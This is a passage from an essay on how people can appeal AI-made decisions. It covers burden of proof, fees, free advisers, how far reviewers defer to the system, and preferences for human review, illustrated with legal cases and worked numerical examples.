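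European discrimination law has used the second approach for opaque pay systems since 1989. The Danish company Danfoss gave employees pay supplements for qualities such as flexibility, but employees couldn't tell how it had calculated theirs. Men earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same pay grades. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system is this opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of workers, the employer has to prove that it doesn't discriminate, so a woman didn't have to explain how the system had treated her. Similarly, under American law, if an employer fails to keep proper records of working hours, employees can rely on a reasonable estimate of their unpaid hours, and the employer has to disprove it.

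Suppose 40 out of 100 appeals are against wrong refusals. The reviewer decides 50 cases correctly but can't decide the other 50, of which 20 are wrong refusals and 30 are right ones. If the appellant has the burden of proof, those 20 wrong refusals stand. If the organisation has it and offers no evidence, the reviewer corrects the 20 but also reverses the 30 right ones. But the burden gives the organisation a reason to produce its records. If these justify 24 of the 30 right refusals, the reviewer still corrects the 20 wrong ones and reverses only six right ones.

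One objection is that people with weak cases will appeal in the hope that the organisation has lost its records. If 100 more people appealed against correct refusals, and the same proportions applied, the reviewer would make another 10 undeserved reversals, bringing the total to 16. That is still fewer than the 20 corrections, but with enough further weak appeals, undeserved reversals would outnumber corrections.

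One reply is that appellants can still have to prove something first. Danfoss's employees had to show the pay gap, and Huang and Grote would have appellants show a serious possibility of error. The organisation can also limit its losses by keeping the records, and much of what it needs to justify a model will be the same in every appeal. These replies are good for a lender that makes thousands of similar decisions with one model. They are weaker for a small charity that bought its software and can't get the records from the supplier, although a contract could require the supplier to provide them.

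The burden also has little effect if losing has little consequence. Social media platforms kept losing by default at Appeals Centre Europe and still didn't send the content.

Automatic reversal is also a bad remedy when it would harm someone else. If a hospital lost its records of how it had ranked kidney patients, moving the appellant up the list would push another patient down. The hospital should instead have to reassess the appellant from scratch.

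### Fees, advisers and deference

Cohen and colleagues mention charging the losing party as an alternative to a flat fee for appealing. In the earlier insurer example, where wrongly refused patients won 80% of their appeals and rightly refused patients won 20%, no flat fee suited both a $10,000 treatment and a $1,000 one.

Now suppose patients pay $3,000 only if they lose. For the $10,000 treatment, a wrongly refused patient gains $7,400 on average by appealing (0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $3,000), while a rightly refused one loses $400. For the $1,000 treatment, the wrongly refused patient gains $200 and the rightly refused one loses $2,200. With the same charge, only wrongly refused patients gain on average from appealing in both cases, because people with weak appeals are more likely to pay it.

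But it also means that one in five wrongly refused patients would lose the appeal and owe $3,000 for treatment they should have received. Someone who couldn't afford that risk wouldn't appeal. And like any fee, it works only if people know whether they were wrongly refused.

Britain's experience suggests that flat fees often don't deter mainly weak claims. From 2013, people had to pay up to £1,200 to take an employer to a tribunal, partly because the government hoped to deter weak claims. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded also fell, as the UK Supreme Court noted when it struck down the fees in 2017. If the fees had mainly deterred people with weak claims, that share should have risen. The kinds of claim people brought may also have changed, so this isn't a clean test, but it counts against flat fees.

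Free advisers help people who don't know how strong their case is. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to challenge a benefit cut, and that free legal services have very little capacity. But more advisers might not lead to more correct decisions. In a randomised trial by the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Cassandra Pattanayak, Harvard law students offered free representation to some people in disputes over unemployment benefit. The offer delayed the cases and had no significant effect on who won. Many people without the offer found help elsewhere, and the officials who heard these cases asked many questions themselves.

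Everyone in that trial had already sought help, so it doesn't show whether advisers could reach people who would otherwise never have appealed. Reaching those people may be advisers' most useful job in appeals against AI decisions, along with recognising a fault they have seen in other clients' cases, as Legal Aid did in Arkansas.

How much a reviewer should defer to an AI system also depends on which of them is better placed to judge the question. The system's main advantage is that it was trained on thousands of past cases. It therefore makes sense to defer to its estimate of how often people with a certain record default, provided an audit has confirmed the estimate. The system has no such advantage in judging whether the record is accurate or what it leaves out, so the reviewer should decide those questions afresh.

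| Who can tell that the decision was wrong? | Example | Fee or help | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | A homeowner wrongly accused of illegal letting | A small charge for those who lose | A fresh decision on the facts |
| A professional who knows the person | A patient whose doctor knows that she can't stand | No charge, and the doctor may file | A fresh decision by a clinician |
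| A specialist with access to the system | A disabled person whose diagnosis the software mishandles | A free adviser who sees many such cases | The organisation has to justify the result |
| Only someone who compares many people | A patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over | Little use, as she may not know of any decision | An audit, then a correction for everyone affected |

### What people prefer

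People generally say they would rather have a human than an algorithm review an algorithm's decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that this is because humans seem easier to influence, which gives people a better chance of the result they want. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers.

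There are good reasons to consider such preferences. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they get reasons they can understand. But Ho, Marcus and Ray warn agencies against judging the quality of their decisions by surveying recipients, since this may push decision-makers towards results that please recipients.

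Suppose one reviewer reverses 90% of wrong refusals and 70% of correct ones, while another reverses 75% of wrong refusals and 15% of correct ones. The second is much better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, with a gap of 60 percentage points between the two reversal rates, compared with 20 for the first. Yet every appellant, whether wrongly or correctly refused, has a better chance of winning with the first reviewer.
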